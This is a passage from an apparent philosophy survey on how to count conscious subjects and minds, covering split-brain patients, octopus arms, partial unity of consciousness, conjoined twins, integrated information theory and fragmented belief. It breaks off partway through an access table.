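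One can also accept the evidence and still think a second subject unlikely. In a summary for the research organization Rethink Priorities, Gottlieb calls the step from access disunity to phenomenal disunity highly contentious, and he puts the probability that split-brain patients contain more than one subject at no more than 0.1. He reaches this figure, which is a personal judgement, after assuming that an animal has one subject unless there is strong evidence of more. Someone who started without that assumption could reasonably give a higher figure.

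The unity thesis is the other weak point, since the duplication strategy gives someone like Marks no reason to accept it.

### Direct and indirect effects

The mind-first strategy doesn't depend on the unity thesis. It has three steps:

1. Decide which processes in the animal are mental, and choose a relation that holds between two mental states if and only if they belong to one mind.
2. Find out which states stand in that relation, and count the minds.
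3. Use some test of consciousness to decide which minds are conscious.

Gottlieb and Fischer point out that this strategy requires more theory than the duplication strategy, which needs no account of what makes a process mental and no test of consciousness. Phenomenal unity can't be the relation used in this strategy's first step, because it holds only between conscious states and the strategy has to allow for minds that have none.

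Schechter offers a relation that could serve this purpose. She starts from the idea that a mental state is a perception or a belief because of how it affects other mental states. Perceptions cause beliefs, for example, but beliefs don't normally cause perceptions. If I believe that my hairbrush is under the bed, I may look there and see it, but my belief causes this perception only by making me move and look. If effects of this kind counted, beliefs would cause perceptions as often as perceptions cause beliefs, and we would lose the distinction between them. So Schechter thinks our concepts of mental states are based on direct interaction, meaning interaction that doesn't go through action and perception.

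On her view, a thinker is a system in which mental states can affect one another directly in these characteristic ways. In most people, seeing the word KEY leads directly to the judgement that the word was KEY. In a split-brain patient whose right hemisphere sees the word, the speaking hemisphere reaches that judgement only by watching the left hand point to a key. Two people's minds also affect each other only through behaviour and sensation, as *The Subject in Neuropsychology* (2015) notes.

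The criterion allows for indirect interaction within a single mind, as when you write yourself a note today and read it tomorrow. It also allows that some states of one mind never affect each other directly, since wanting it to be sunny isn't supposed to make you believe that it is. The test is whether the states of one system can generally affect those of the other as such states should. Schechter adds that each system must be complex enough to be a thinker without the other. A visual system that can't want or decide anything isn't a second mind, however isolated it is. But R and L could be exactly alike, even in personality, and still be two thinkers.

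Luke Roelofs, commenting on Schechter's account, asked what counts as an action. If directing your attention or trying to remember a name is an action, many ordinary processes within one mind become indirect. If only muscular movements count, states that seem to involve the body are a problem. Perhaps I can tell that I am afraid only because I feel my heart pounding. Schechter replies that even if every emotion required such a detour, this wouldn't split a person into two thinkers, because the person's visual perceptions would still directly produce perceptual judgements. This answers the objection about emotion, but it implies that some direct connections count for more than others, and the criterion doesn't specify exactly which.

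There is also a risk of circularity. An action is something an agent does, and a perception is something a subject has, so we seem to need to know which subjects there are before we can tell whether an interaction goes through action and perception. One could avoid this by defining an indirect route physically, without mentioning subjects, as one in which a signal leaves the nervous system, for example by moving a muscle, and returns through the senses. Schechter concedes a milder circularity. She thinks we begin with physically separate candidates, such as the two hemispheres, and then revise our list of thinkers based on how they behave. This seems harmless, as long as the evidence can overturn the first list.

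Krista and Tatiana Hogan are a problem for the physical description, though. They are conjoined twins whose brains are joined at the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. Some evidence suggests that Krista can visually experience what Tatiana is looking at while her own eyes are closed. If one twin's experience directly causes the other's, the criterion, read strictly, would make them one mind. Schechter thinks we already know that they are two thinkers, and concludes that two minds can interact directly to some extent. If so, the number of minds depends on the amount and kind of direct interaction. Roelofs suggested that a device linking two people's brains might raise the same problem.

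Split-brain patients raise it too. Schechter thinks the hardest objection to her view is that the remaining connections beneath the cortex let the hemispheres affect each other directly, especially in controlling movement. She answers that this happens at a low level of motor control and doesn't seem to join the hemispheres' intentions, so each can still make its own decisions. In her book she accepts that patients lie on a spectrum. She thinks at least four, including J.W. and L.B., have two minds, but doubts that N.G. does, because N.G.'s hemispheres are less independent. This makes the criterion vague, but it can still give a clear answer at either end of the spectrum.

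### The octopus

An octopus has about 500 million neurons, of which about 350 million are in its arms. *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* (Carls-Diamante, 2022) gives 45 to 50 million for the brain itself, so each arm has nearly as many neurons as the brain. Only about 30,000 nerve fibres connect the arms, the brain and the large lobes that process vision. The brain doesn't seem to contain a point-by-point map of the body, and when researchers stimulate its highest motor centres, several arms make the same movement. Apparently the brain selects an action and the arms control the details. A severed arm can keep gripping things for up to three hours, and it flinches and pulls away when pricked with a needle.

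These facts have led some philosophers to ask whether an octopus contains up to nine subjects, one for the brain and one for each arm. The duplication strategy can't help answer this. We know that half a human brain can support experience because we have met people who live with only half. But we know of no conscious creature that an octopus's arm duplicates. A severed arm is a fairly good duplicate of an attached one, but we don't know whether it feels anything either. The whole octopus is probably conscious, but an arm doesn't duplicate it.

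The mind-first strategy can at least get started, because there is a proposed test for separate minds. Gottlieb and Fischer report that Carls-Diamante counts a system as cognitive if it can coordinate sensation and movement, and as a separate mind if it is anatomically distinct and can do its work without the others. The human visual cortex fails this test because it would no longer process anything visual if surgeons removed it. An octopus's arm passes, partly because the arm itself stores the pattern of movement for fetching food.

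Gottlieb and Fischer object that the behaviour of a severed arm is poor evidence about an arm that is still attached. Inferring one from the other would also imply that every human being has two minds now, because she would have two after split-brain surgery. Carls-Diamante herself seems to accept that the brain-based system includes the others while the animal is whole. Cutting off an arm may instead create a new mind, much as an amoeba becomes two when it divides, in which case an intact octopus would have only one.

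Schechter's criterion doesn't rely on severed arms, but the evidence is mixed. In one experiment, octopuses used sight to guide a single arm through a maze. Visual information goes to the brain, not the arm, so the brain must have affected the arm directly, through nerves, which suggests one mind. But if an octopus has to watch its arm to find out where it is, information from arm to brain travels through behaviour and perception, as it does between two people. The criterion doesn't cover cases where the interaction is direct one way and indirect the other.

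Even if an octopus's arms are separate minds, we would still have to show that they are conscious. *Cephalopod Behavior* traces Carls-Diamante's case to the "isomorphism thesis", which relates the structure of an animal's consciousness to that of its nervous system. Even if the thesis is true, it applies only to parts that are conscious. Human smell and colour vision depend on different parts of the brain, but nobody infers two subjects from that. People also process a great deal of information unconsciously, so skilful movement doesn't show that an arm has experiences.

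Gottlieb and Fischer also apply several theories of consciousness. According to global workspace theory, a state is conscious when a central system makes it available for reasoning, planning and report. An octopus may have such a system, but each arm would need its own. On higher-order theories, each arm would have to be aware of its own mental states, and there is no evidence that any arm is. Integrated information theory attributes consciousness to very simple systems, but only where integration reaches a local maximum, and nobody knows whether that happens in an attached arm.

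Reactions to injury don't settle whether an octopus's arm feels pain. A severed arm pulls away from a needle, but the legs of people with a complete spinal cord injury also pull away from stimuli they can't feel. Robyn Crook injected acid into octopuses' arms and concluded that the brain, not the arm, processes information about injury. The octopus may feel pain in its arm without the arm itself feeling anything.

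Gottlieb gives a probability of 0.025 to the hypothesis that an octopus normally contains up to nine subjects who can fare well or badly. We lack evidence that the arms are conscious, but we also lack evidence that they are not, so this low figure depends heavily on his assumption that an animal contains one subject by default. That assumption seems reasonable here, because the case for several minds in the intact animal is weak. Carls-Diamante presents consciousness in the arms only as a possibility, and acknowledges growing evidence that octopuses have a unified consciousness.

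### Two minds and one person

The procedures count subjects and minds, but not persons. Schechter finds each of three claims about split-brain patients attractive, though they can't all be true: the patient has two minds, the patient is one person, and each person has exactly one mind. Most philosophers reject one of the first two, but she rejects the third.

Her argument that there is only one person depends on what she calls self-distinction. I ordinarily tell myself apart from other people through my body. I feel its posture from the inside and can move it just by intending to, and I can't do either with anyone else's. R and L feel and move the same body, so each can distinguish the patient from everybody else this way, but not itself from the other. R can't feel embarrassed in front of L any more than I can in front of my left hand. Schechter thinks a person must be able to see themselves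 as someone whom others can think about and judge. R and L can't see themselves this way in relation to each other, so they can't relate to each other as two persons, and together they make up one.

This also helps explain why the patient doesn't notice two minds in her body. L notices that the body sometimes does things L didn't intend, but people with addictions have similar experiences when they quit and relapse within hours. They wonder what is wrong with them rather than conclude that someone else is in there. Patients with a history of severe seizures are also used to losing control, and they know that surgeons have operated on their brains.

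Someone who denies that self-conception can settle the number of persons might describe two people in separate rooms who steer the same robot, see only through its cameras and have never heard of each other. Each believes that she alone controls everything the robot does, and neither can pick out the other's contribution. They are still two persons, so both are mistaken. The objector could argue that R and L may be mistaken in the same way.

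Schechter can reply that the people in the rooms have separate bodies and could discover each other by walking out. R and L share one body, so they lack an ability, not just a piece of information. This is a real difference, but it makes the shared body more important than anyone's conception of herself. It also leaves open whether R and L could later become two persons. Schechter allows that they could tell themselves apart on theoretical grounds, and Roelofs wonders what a patient would think after reading a book that told her she was two. R and L might learn to leave each other messages and make promises to each other. If that made them two persons, the change would have happened without further surgery. That is hard to accept if persons exist regardless of how they relate to others, but less so if being a person partly consists in living among other persons.

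A further objection comes from the duplication strategy. L closely resembles a patient who has lost the right hemisphere, and that patient is a person. If being a person depends only on a thing's own make-up, L is a person too, and if R also has the required make-up, there are two persons. Schechter is willing to suppose, for the sake of argument, that R and L each have the intrinsic abilities of a person, but she denies that they are two persons because of how they are related. She therefore has to reject for persons the kind of principle that the duplication strategy applies to experience. Her position is consistent, because being a person, unlike being in pain, might require relations to other people. But a critic who thinks of persons the way Schechter thinks of subjects has no reason to agree with her.

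Critics who agree that self-conception is irrelevant may still count differently. Olson would count one person in the patient because there is one animal, but someone who identifies a person with a connected set of memories, beliefs and intentions would probably count two.

The number of subjects matters most when we want to hold someone responsible. Suppose that R decides to steal a watch and takes it with the left hand, while L has no such intention and is astonished to find it there. On Schechter's view one person stole the watch, and L will probably ask "Why did I do that?" But Schechter also holds that R and L are separate agents who can make their own decisions, and L did not make this one. The police can't arrest R without arresting L, because they share a body. That is a good practical reason to treat them as one person, but it doesn't make L any guiltier.

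## Partial unity and counts that are not whole numbers

The duplication and mind-first strategies both assume that there is a whole number of subjects to find. Nagel (1971), in *Brain bisection and the unity of consciousness*, denied this for split-brain patients. He argued that no plausible interpretation gives them a countable number of minds, whether one or two, and not just that the number is hard to discover. Salisbury (2023), in *The Unity of Consciousness and the First-Person Perspective*, explains that Nagel thought our ordinary idea of a person is of something countable, and that these patients don't fit it. According to *Split Brains*, Derek Parfit came to a similar conclusion. Salisbury adds that we count minds partly to help us imagine another's point of view, so it may be useful to count a patient as two in some contexts and as one in others.

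Nagel's claim leaves open how anyone's experiences could be arranged to make neither one mind nor two. The main candidate for such an arrangement is partial unity.

### A chain of three experiences

In *Counting Minds and Mental States*, Jonathan Vogel describes a split-brain patient who feels an object with her left hand, sees something on her right, and hears a siren. There is something it is like for her to feel the object while hearing the siren, and to hear the siren while seeing what is on her right, but nothing it is like for her to have the touch and the sight together. If she has only one experience of the siren, her consciousness is partially unified.

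Most philosophers have assumed that phenomenal unity is transitive, as being the same height is. If one experience is unified with a second, and the second with a third, then the first is unified with the third. Someone who thinks the patient has two streams of consciousness can keep this assumption by counting two experiences of the siren, one unified with the touch and the other with the sight.

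Lockwood (1994), in *Issues of Unity and Objectivity*, recalls what led him to defend partial unity in a 1989 book. He had tried to imagine staying conscious while a surgeon cut his corpus callosum one fibre at a time. If he had one consciousness at the start and two at the end, he thought, the change had to be gradual. He suggested that the links between pairs of experiences might disappear one by one. This helped him make sense of Nagel's suggestion that unity is not all or nothing, which he had been inclined to dismiss as confused.

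Lockwood's example was an experiment in which researchers flashed a mildly pornographic picture to a patient's right hemisphere. Both hemispheres showed embarrassment and arousal, but the one that controls speech couldn't say why. Perhaps there was one embarrassment, arising beneath the cortex and unified separately with the thoughts in each hemisphere. By 1994 Lockwood was agnostic about this, because the evidence fits two matching embarrassments equally well.

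### One experience or two alike

In *Unity and Objectivity*, Hurley (1994) discusses more puzzling results from the psychologist Justine Sergent. Sergent flashed one numeral to each hemisphere and had split-brain patients answer by pressing a lever. When she asked whether the numerals were the same or different, they did no better than chance. When she asked which number was higher, they answered easily and accurately. Yet anyone who knows that one number is higher than another has enough information to infer that they are different. In a third experiment, the patients could also indicate, well above chance, that two numbers were equal, as long as the instructions avoided the words "same" and "different".

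Sergent suggested that information about quantity reaches both hemispheres but information about the identity of the numerals does not. She made no claim about consciousness, so Hurley constructs an imaginary case that does. In it, a patient consciously sees a 6 on the left and a 7 on the right, and is conscious that the number on the right is higher. This awareness of which number is higher is unified with seeing the 6 and with seeing the 7, but seeing the 6 is not unified with seeing the 7.

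The patient might instead have two such awarenesses, one in each hemisphere. Hurley points out that the patient could never tell which description was true. Introspection can reveal what an experience is like, but not whether it is the same individual experience as another one exactly like it. If there is a fact of the matter, something outside the contents of consciousness must determine it.

Marcel (1994) objects that Sergent's data may have little to do with consciousness. Hurley accepts that the patients may have used unconscious information. She also concedes that intentions can change what a person perceives, which is more damaging to the case for partial unity. When someone with paralysed eye muscles tries to look to the right, the world seems to jump to the right, although the light on the eye hasn't changed. Sergent's patients may therefore have had different experiences when comparing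 quantities than when comparing numerals, and the whole chain need not have been present at any one moment.

Until we know which brain processes make up an experience, we can't count experiences by counting processes. If a single process beneath the cortex produced the embarrassment, perhaps there was one embarrassment. Hurley replies that this confuses an experience with what carries it, since one connected region could carry the same content twice. She also thinks that a person born without a corpus callosum might unify her consciousness through movements and sensations. Lockwood finds this absurd, because by the same reasoning conjoined twins with separate brains could come to share a consciousness just by signalling to each other from birth. He is probably right that the brain is the place to look.

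Vogel also worries about what makes partially unified experiences one stream. If an unbroken chain of links is enough, then two experiences at opposite ends of a very long chain belong to one stream even though they have almost nothing to do with each other. Suppose instead that a stream can have at most three links, and that a subject has a chain of four experiences. If she also hears a bell, and that experience comes between two of the others, the chain has four links and must break into two streams. Nothing determines where it breaks, and it is hard to believe that hearing a bell would have made one of her other experiences a different experience.

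A defender should probably refuse to set a limit. Vogel grants that without one the number of streams would apparently be as definite as the links. But then a partially unified patient has exactly one stream, so partial unity doesn't by itself produce a count that isn't a whole number.

### Whether anyone could imagine it

Many philosophers reject partial unity because they can't imagine it. You can imagine the touch with the siren, and the siren with the sight, but once you hold all three in mind, you have imagined them all together. Being unable to imagine partial unity proves little, since people can't imagine a bat's experience of echolocation either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stronger version of the objection, on which nothing would count as imagining partial unity.

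Schechter (2014) replies that nothing would count as imagining two separate streams from within either, because no single point of view includes both. If the objection worked, we could know that each patient has one stream without examining any of them. She thinks it unacceptable to settle the matter that way.

An opponent could answer that you can imagine two separate streams one after the other and leave nothing out, whereas if you imagine the two halves of the chain in turn, you leave out the fact that they contain the same experience of the siren. But if Hurley is right, this sameness has no feel, so there is nothing to imagine. The difficulty is to say what makes it one experience, and imagination can't help with that.

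Schwitzgebel and Nelson think the objection contains a hidden contradiction, since it requires us to imagine, in a unified way, experiences that are not unified. They suggest that a creature with a partially unified imagination might be able to imagine them. In 1994, Lockwood was still unsure whether the idea of partial unity made sense. If it did, he thought, it might be like "being my own absent-minded self, only more so".

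### One experience with two owners

Schechter rejects partial unity in split-brain patients for a different reason. Suppose we have independent grounds for thinking that a patient contains two subjects, such as each hemisphere controlling a different hand based on what it knows. If the patient has only one experience of the siren, it belongs to both subjects. But Schechter holds that an experience's identity depends partly on whose it is, so the two subjects must have two experiences, even if these are otherwise exactly alike.

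This objection works only for someone who already accepts that there are two subjects, and a defender of partial unity may say there is one subject with a partially unified consciousness. The ownership principle is also open to doubt. According to the encyclopedia, if subjects depend on physical processes, two subjects might share some of those processes, and the shared part might be enough to produce an experience. It would then be natural to say that one experience has two owners, much as two houses can share a wall. Schechter's principle rules this out, but she needs a further argument that such sharing is impossible.

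### Joining two brains

Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue for a broader claim, that the number of subjects need not always be a definite whole number. By a subject they mean a bundle of unified experiences. Their argument has the following steps:

1. Conscious experience depends on the complex structure and composition of bodies and brains.
2. The processes that matter for consciousness and its unity come in degrees, or have borderline cases.
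3. One could therefore join two conscious brains gradually, one connection at a time, until there was a single subject.
4. During this process, either the number of subjects never changes, or there are no subjects at any stage, or the number changes suddenly, or it changes gradually.
5. There are subjects, and their number changes.
6. It is implausible that the change must always be sudden.
7. So in some possible cases the number of subjects is not a definite whole number.

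They defend the second step by going through theories of consciousness. On global workspace theory, for example, a central system might make information available to 85 per cent of the other systems, or to one cluster of them but not another. *Conscious Subjects Needn't Be Determinately Countable* (Schwitzgebel 2024) notes that many workspace theorists think information either stays local or "ignites" across the whole brain. If so, borderline cases may be rare in humans, but a creature built differently could still have them.

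The third step comes from Luke Roelofs, who rejects the fifth, though. Roelofs holds that any collection of concrete things, however loosely connected, is a conscious subject, so connecting two brains doesn't change the number of subjects. Few philosophers will want to accept this view to avoid the conclusion.

Most of the dispute is about the sixth step. One objection is that small changes can have sudden effects, as when water freezes or an overloaded beam snaps. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2023), in *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*, reply that there is no reason to expect a sudden change in how a system works every time someone joins two minds, let alone at exactly the point where the number of subjects is supposed to change. Even freezing water passes through intermediate states. Their opponent has to say that no possible way of joining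 two subjects includes a borderline moment.

An opponent could also say that experience has sharp boundaries even when the processes underlying it don't, because either there is something it is like to be a thing or there isn't. Then two systems that differed by one connection and answered every question the same way could contain different numbers of subjects. Schwitzgebel and Nelson find this inelegant, and it does separate experience from everything we use to detect it. But it isn't contradictory, and someone who can't make sense of half a point of view may prefer it. Schwitzgebel and Nelson's argument makes definite whole numbers look like a lucky feature of animals like us, but doesn't prove that they are.

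### Indeterminate and intermediate numbers

The number of subjects in a system is indeterminate if there is no fact about which number is correct, as there may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald. It is intermediate if there is a correct number and it lies between whole numbers. Suppose a global workspace of size 1,000 produced no subjects and a workspace of size 2,000 produced exactly one. A workspace of size 1,500 might then produce half a subject, or some other fraction if the number did not rise evenly with size.

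Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue only that either indeterminate or fractional numbers of subjects are possible. They find that other philosophers accept indeterminacy more readily, and they admit that it isn't obvious what would make something 0.8 of a subject rather than some other fraction. But fractional numbers have an advantage if, as some philosophers think, phenomenal unity is a fundamental feature of reality and nothing fundamental can be vague. Unity then couldn't be indeterminate, but it could still come in definite degrees.

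Partial unity can also make the number of subjects unclear. In the case called Tiny Overlap, two aliens' brains share a little tissue. Each alien has a million experiences of its own, and they share one, the faint sound of a distant motor. It seems natural to count two subjects. In Massive Overlap, a million experiences are all unified with one another, but a green dot on the far left and a red dot on the far right are each unified with everything except the other. Here it seems natural to count one very slightly disunified subject. If the aliens' brains slowly fused, the first case would turn into the second, and somewhere in the middle neither "one" nor "two" would seem right.

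Counting each overlapping field as a subject would restore exact counts, just as the numbers from 1 to 999,999 and the numbers from 2 to 1,000,000 form exactly two sets. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that Massive Overlap would then contain two subjects because of a pair of dots. Schwitzgebel's 2024 post describes a harder case for this method, in which two million processes sit in a row and each can influence any process up to a million places away. If every distinct group of mutually influencing neighbours counted as a subject, there would be about two million subjects, nearly all of them almost identical to the next. Someone who rejects this method can accept every fact about overlap and still deny that "subject" is a useful name for each overlapping field.

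### An orbiting computer and 200 robots

In their 2023 paper, Schwitzgebel and Nelson describe a machine, adapted from Ann Leckie's novel *Ancillary Justice*, whose possible counts are much further apart. A computer orbits a planet and communicates with 200 humanoid robots on the surface. Schwitzgebel and Nelson assume that a computer can be conscious and that consciousness depends on how a system processes information. If the computer does all the processing and the robots only relay what their cameras and microphones pick up, there is one mind. If the robots do all the processing and the computer only passes on messages, there are 200. If the computer and the robots each do their own processing and the messages between them carry little information, there are 201.

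Now suppose the robots and the computer share the work. Sixteen robots judge that half the flowers in a field are blue, and four judge that 70 per cent are. The computer might combine these judgements into an estimate of 54 per cent and send it back, and each robot might then adjust its view. A robot might plan to pick one flower while the computer plans for it to pick another, and the robot would follow the stronger plan, whether that plan came from the robot or the computer. An engineer could take the machine from 201 minds to one by strengthening the connections a little at a time.

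Halfway along, it would be misleading to say that there were 101 subjects, because that suggests a crowd of 101 ordinary people. Schwitzgebel and Nelson compare the case to a complicated sky, which one can describe better by mapping how the clouds cluster than by counting them. The uncertainty also affects ethical questions. If one robot makes a promise, it may be unclear whether that robot or the whole machine is bound by it. If the computer orders a robot into a volcano, it may be unclear whether this is more like ordering a death or sacrificing a limb.

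### The Hogan twins

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, twins whose brains are joined at the thalamus, may be a real example of overlap. According to Schwitzgebel and Nelson, they have different personalities but can report each other's sensory experiences.

The evidence that the twins share experiences is much weaker than the anatomical evidence that they are joined. Schwitzgebel and Nelson cite a magazine article, a television documentary and two papers by philosophers on the twins. None of these is a controlled experiment like those on split-brain patients, so the reports of sharing based on them are better treated as anecdote. In a good test, experimenters would cover one twin's eyes, show the other pictures in random order, and prevent the twins from whispering or signalling with their shared movements.

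Even a perfect score on that test would show only that information had crossed from one brain to the other. Signals from Tatiana's eyes might produce one visual experience that both twins have, or two matching experiences, one in each twin. Hurley's problem arises again, and neither twin could solve it by introspection. If they share an experience, their case resembles Tiny Overlap, and the sharing gives little reason to doubt that they are two subjects.

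### The exclusion rule

Integrated information theory allows none of these cases. Its exclusion rule is based on the claim that every experience is definite, and it requires the system that supports an experience to have more cause-effect power, measured as Φ, than any system that overlaps it. So conscious systems can't overlap or contain one another, and the number of subjects is always a whole number. If the theory is true, Krista and Tatiana can't share an experience, although they could have separate experiences that are alike.

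The neuroscientist Christof Koch defends the rule with evidence from split-brain patients in his abstract for *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026), a Cognitive Neuroscience Society conference session. As a surgeon cuts through the corpus callosum, Φ for the two hemispheres together falls. At some point, cutting a few more fibres takes it below the value for one of the hemispheres alone, and one mind suddenly becomes two. Koch takes the recent patients to support this, since those with complete cuts show the classic signs of disconnection, while BT, whose cut was partial, seems to have a single mind.

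Schwitzgebel and Nelson object that the rule draws implausibly sharp lines, since a tiny structural difference could make an enormous difference to the number of subjects. A defender can reply that the rule compares two quantities, and the result of a comparison can change suddenly even when both quantities change smoothly, just as one more vote can decide an election. This makes the jump less mysterious, but patients on either side of it would still behave almost identically.

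For the same reason, the split-brain evidence can't show that the change from one subject to two is abrupt, as Koch wants it to. BT and the patients with complete cuts are far apart on the scale, so they would be near opposite ends even if the change were gradual. J.K.N., who could combine only some kinds of information, looks more like an intermediate case, though he may only have lost some access.

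Researchers also disagree about the patients with complete cuts. At the same session, Michael Miller reported that some of his group's patients showed no sign of unified control when they took a version of Pinto's test while a camera tracked their eyes. But Edward de Haan defended the conclusion of Pinto's team that the operation need not create two conscious agents. If he is right, these patients don't clearly have the two minds that Koch's argument requires.

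## Knowledge that a person cannot access

When a split-brain patient's left hand picks out a key that he says he never saw, something in him seems to know about the key. This suggests an argument for a second subject that doesn't mention streams of consciousness:

1. The patient's body contains knowledge that the patient can't report.
2. All knowledge belongs to some subject.
3. A subject can access whatever it knows.
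4. So the knowledge belongs to a subject other than the patient.

The second subject would probably be mute, so "access" must be meant in Block's sense, which doesn't require speech. The argument therefore also needs the assumption that the patient's failure to report the key is a failure of access in this wider sense. Its conclusion is weaker than it looks, because "subject" here means only something that knows. At most, the argument would establish what Gottlieb and Fischer call a "merely minded" subject, one that perceives and thinks but has no experiences. Even so, the argument fails, because ordinary people can't always access what they know.

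### Healthy people with poor access

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe a man, Jack, who rarely sees his neighbour, Beatrice Ogden. If you ask him who lives in apartment 23-H, he says he knows but can't recall the name. If you ask how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he answers at once that she lives in 23-H. Jack had the information all along, yet nobody would conclude that a second subject in him knows her name.

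People also fail to use knowledge that they could easily report. Lai (2025), in *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox*, imagines getting an email that cancels afternoon classes because of severe weather. He decides to spend the free afternoon at the gym, finds it closed too, and slaps his forehead, which suggests that he already knew the weather would close the gym but didn't think of it.

A defender of the argument could retreat to the weaker premise that a subject can report whatever it knows when someone asks in the right way. Jack and the gym-goer meet this condition, but the patient apparently doesn't, since he can't name the key until he sees what his hand has chosen. However, skilled movement is a problem even for the weaker premise. As Elga and Rayo point out, a cyclist typically begins a right turn by steering left. Every competent cyclist uses this information, but most would say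 the opposite if you asked them how to turn, and might do so even if you asked several times.

The defender may answer that cyclists have a skill rather than knowledge of a fact. Elga and Rayo suggest that the difference between skill and factual knowledge may itself be a difference in what the information is available for. But other cases of inaccessible information don't involve skill.

### Information that never becomes belief

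*Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978), by the philosopher Stephen Stich, starts with grammar. People who are shown a few grammatical and ungrammatical sentences can sort new ones very consistently, even if they have never studied grammar, but they can't say how they do it. Stich thinks their judgements probably depend on stored information about the grammar of their language. Speakers can't simply report this information, so linguists have to work hard to discover it.

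Depth perception also uses information that people cannot access. Bela Julesz showed people two identical random patterns of black and white dots, one to each eye, and they saw a flat surface. When he shifted part of one pattern sideways, that part seemed to float in front of the rest or behind it. The viewers' visual systems must have measured the mismatch between the two eyes, but the viewers knew only that some dots looked nearer than others. In another experiment, Eckhard Hess showed men two copies of a photograph of a young woman, one retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men found her more attractive in the retouched photograph but generally couldn't say how the two differed.

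Stich calls such states subdoxastic, meaning that they help to produce beliefs without being beliefs. He thinks they lack two features of beliefs. Normal adults can ordinarily become conscious of their beliefs and report them, and beliefs are also "inferentially promiscuous", in that almost any belief can help lead to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. Suppose you believe that if a certain rule belongs to English grammar, then Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If you also believe that the rule does belong, you will probably conclude that he is. But if your language system merely follows the rule when you speak, you won't draw that conclusion.

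If stored grammar counts as knowledge, then healthy speakers know many things they can't report, whatever they are asked, and even the weaker premise about access is false. If it doesn't, the argument for a second subject needs a reason to count the patient's information about the key as knowledge rather than as another subdoxastic state. There may be such a reason, since picking a key in response to a written word takes more than a single specialized process. But then the argument depends much more on how the patient can use the information than on his inability to report it.

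### Unconscious perception and skill after brain damage

Brain damage can stop people from accessing information they could normally report. Blindsight is the standard example. *Blindsight and shape perception* (1998) reports experiments on two people who had lost the right half of their vision. When they reached for objects on that side, their hands roughly matched the objects' shape, size and orientation before contact, much more closely than chance would predict. They also did modestly better than chance at guessing which of six letters the experimenter had flashed there.

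Elga and Rayo discuss a patient known as D.F., who had visual agnosia, an inability to recognize things by sight despite being able to see. She couldn't say how a slot was slanted or hold up a card at the same angle, but she could post the card through the slot without error. She could use information about the slant to post the card but not to match its angle, even with the same hand and card, so her difficulty wasn't limited to speech.

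In 1988, John Marshall and Peter Halligan reported on P.S., a patient with neglect, a condition in which people fail to notice things on one side, usually the left. They showed her drawings of two houses that were identical except for flames coming out of the left side of one. She said the houses were the same. When they asked which she would prefer to live in, she consistently chose the one that wasn't burning. Gottlieb and Fischer conclude that information about the fire affected her decision although she had no conscious experience of it. Manning and Kartsounis, who gave the test to a man with neglect, think that the reasons patients invent for their choices may also reflect some preconscious awareness of what is on the left.

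P.S.'s choices alone don't show that she recognized a fire. She might have been avoiding a house that was odd in some way she couldn't identify. To tell the difference, researchers would need to add something harmless to the left side, such as shading. Gottlieb and Fischer acknowledge that not everyone accepts unconscious perception. A sceptic can suggest that these patients have faint experiences that they fail to report. But in that case P.S. sees the fire dimly herself, so there is even less reason to suppose that someone else sees it.

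Amnesia separates a skill from the memory of learning it. The best-known patient, H.M., could form almost no new memories of events after surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes in 1953. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He made fewer mistakes over three days of practice, although each day he didn't remember having done it before. H.M. couldn't say where his skill came from, just as P.S. couldn't mention the flames. In both cases the information still helped the patients with what they were trying to do, but only in one or two ways.

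### Beliefs that never meet

The philosopher David Lewis once had three beliefs about Princeton that couldn't all be true. He thought that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Each was an ordinary belief that he could report, unlike his stored knowledge of grammar.

Egan, in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, describes how someone in this position might behave. Asked which way is north, he points at a right angle to the street when he is on Nassau Street and along the tracks when he is on the train. In both places he says that the street and the railway are parallel, and he walks between them accordingly.

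One could describe Lewis as having a single, inconsistent set of beliefs, but Egan thinks this would predict the wrong behaviour. At each moment Lewis acts on a possible layout of Princeton, though not always the same one. Egan therefore follows Lewis's own suggestion that his beliefs were fragmented. In one fragment the street and the railway both run east–west, and in the other they both run north–south. The belief that they are parallel belongs to both fragments. When Lewis noticed the conflict, he decided that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast–southwest. Frank Ramsey called belief a map by which we steer, and Seth Yalcin has suggested an atlas instead, from which we choose different maps on different occasions.

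Such conflicts needn't mean that anything is wrong with a mind. Egan argues that a person whose ways of forming beliefs sometimes go wrong can be better off fragmented, because a bad belief that guides only some of her behaviour does less damage. Searching all of one's memories before every decision would also take too long, so some conflicts will go unnoticed.

Sommer and Lombrozo, in *Do Whales Have Hair?*, tested how often ordinary people have beliefs like Lewis's. In the first of two preregistered experiments, 500 American adults each answered one of four sets of linked questions. One set asked whether whales have hair, whether whales are mammals, and whether all mammals have hair. Some participants got the questions in that order, so they answered the one about whales' hair before being reminded of what they knew about mammals. Others got them in reverse. In the first group, 20.5 per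 cent gave inconsistent answers, compared with 8 per cent in the second. When participants then saw all their answers together, those who had been inconsistent were much more likely than the others to want to change something.

People might also give inconsistent answers because they reinterpret a question. The second experiment, with 274 participants, added questions designed to make people do so, such as whether all ducks lay eggs, whether male ducks do, and whether male ducks are ducks. Among people who answered these inconsistently, 87 per cent blamed their reading of the question and 8 per cent blamed their answers. For questions like those about whales, 42 per cent blamed their answers.

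More than half of the inconsistent participants still blamed their reading of the whale-type questions, so 20 per cent probably overestimates how many had inconsistent beliefs. Sommer and Lombrozo's strictest count, 8 per cent of participants in the second experiment, includes only people who gave inconsistent answers, wanted to revise them and blamed the answers rather than their reading of the questions. Some of them may have made up a view about whales' hair when asked, although they could have answered "I don't know". If even a few held the conflicting beliefs beforehand, healthy people can hold conflicting beliefs about everyday facts until a question brings those beliefs together, and nobody would count an extra subject in a person for that reason.

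### One agent, different information for different tasks

Elga and Rayo describe people who cannot always access what they know using what they call an access table, which lists the situations an agent might be in and the information available to her in each. In their example, many people who know the word "dreamt" and can spell it get stuck when asked whether any English word ends in "mt".

| Situation | Information available |
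|---|---|
| Writing an essay about a dream | "Dreamt" is an English word, spelled d-r-e-a-m-t |
| Answering whether "dreamt" is an English word that ends in "mt" | The same |
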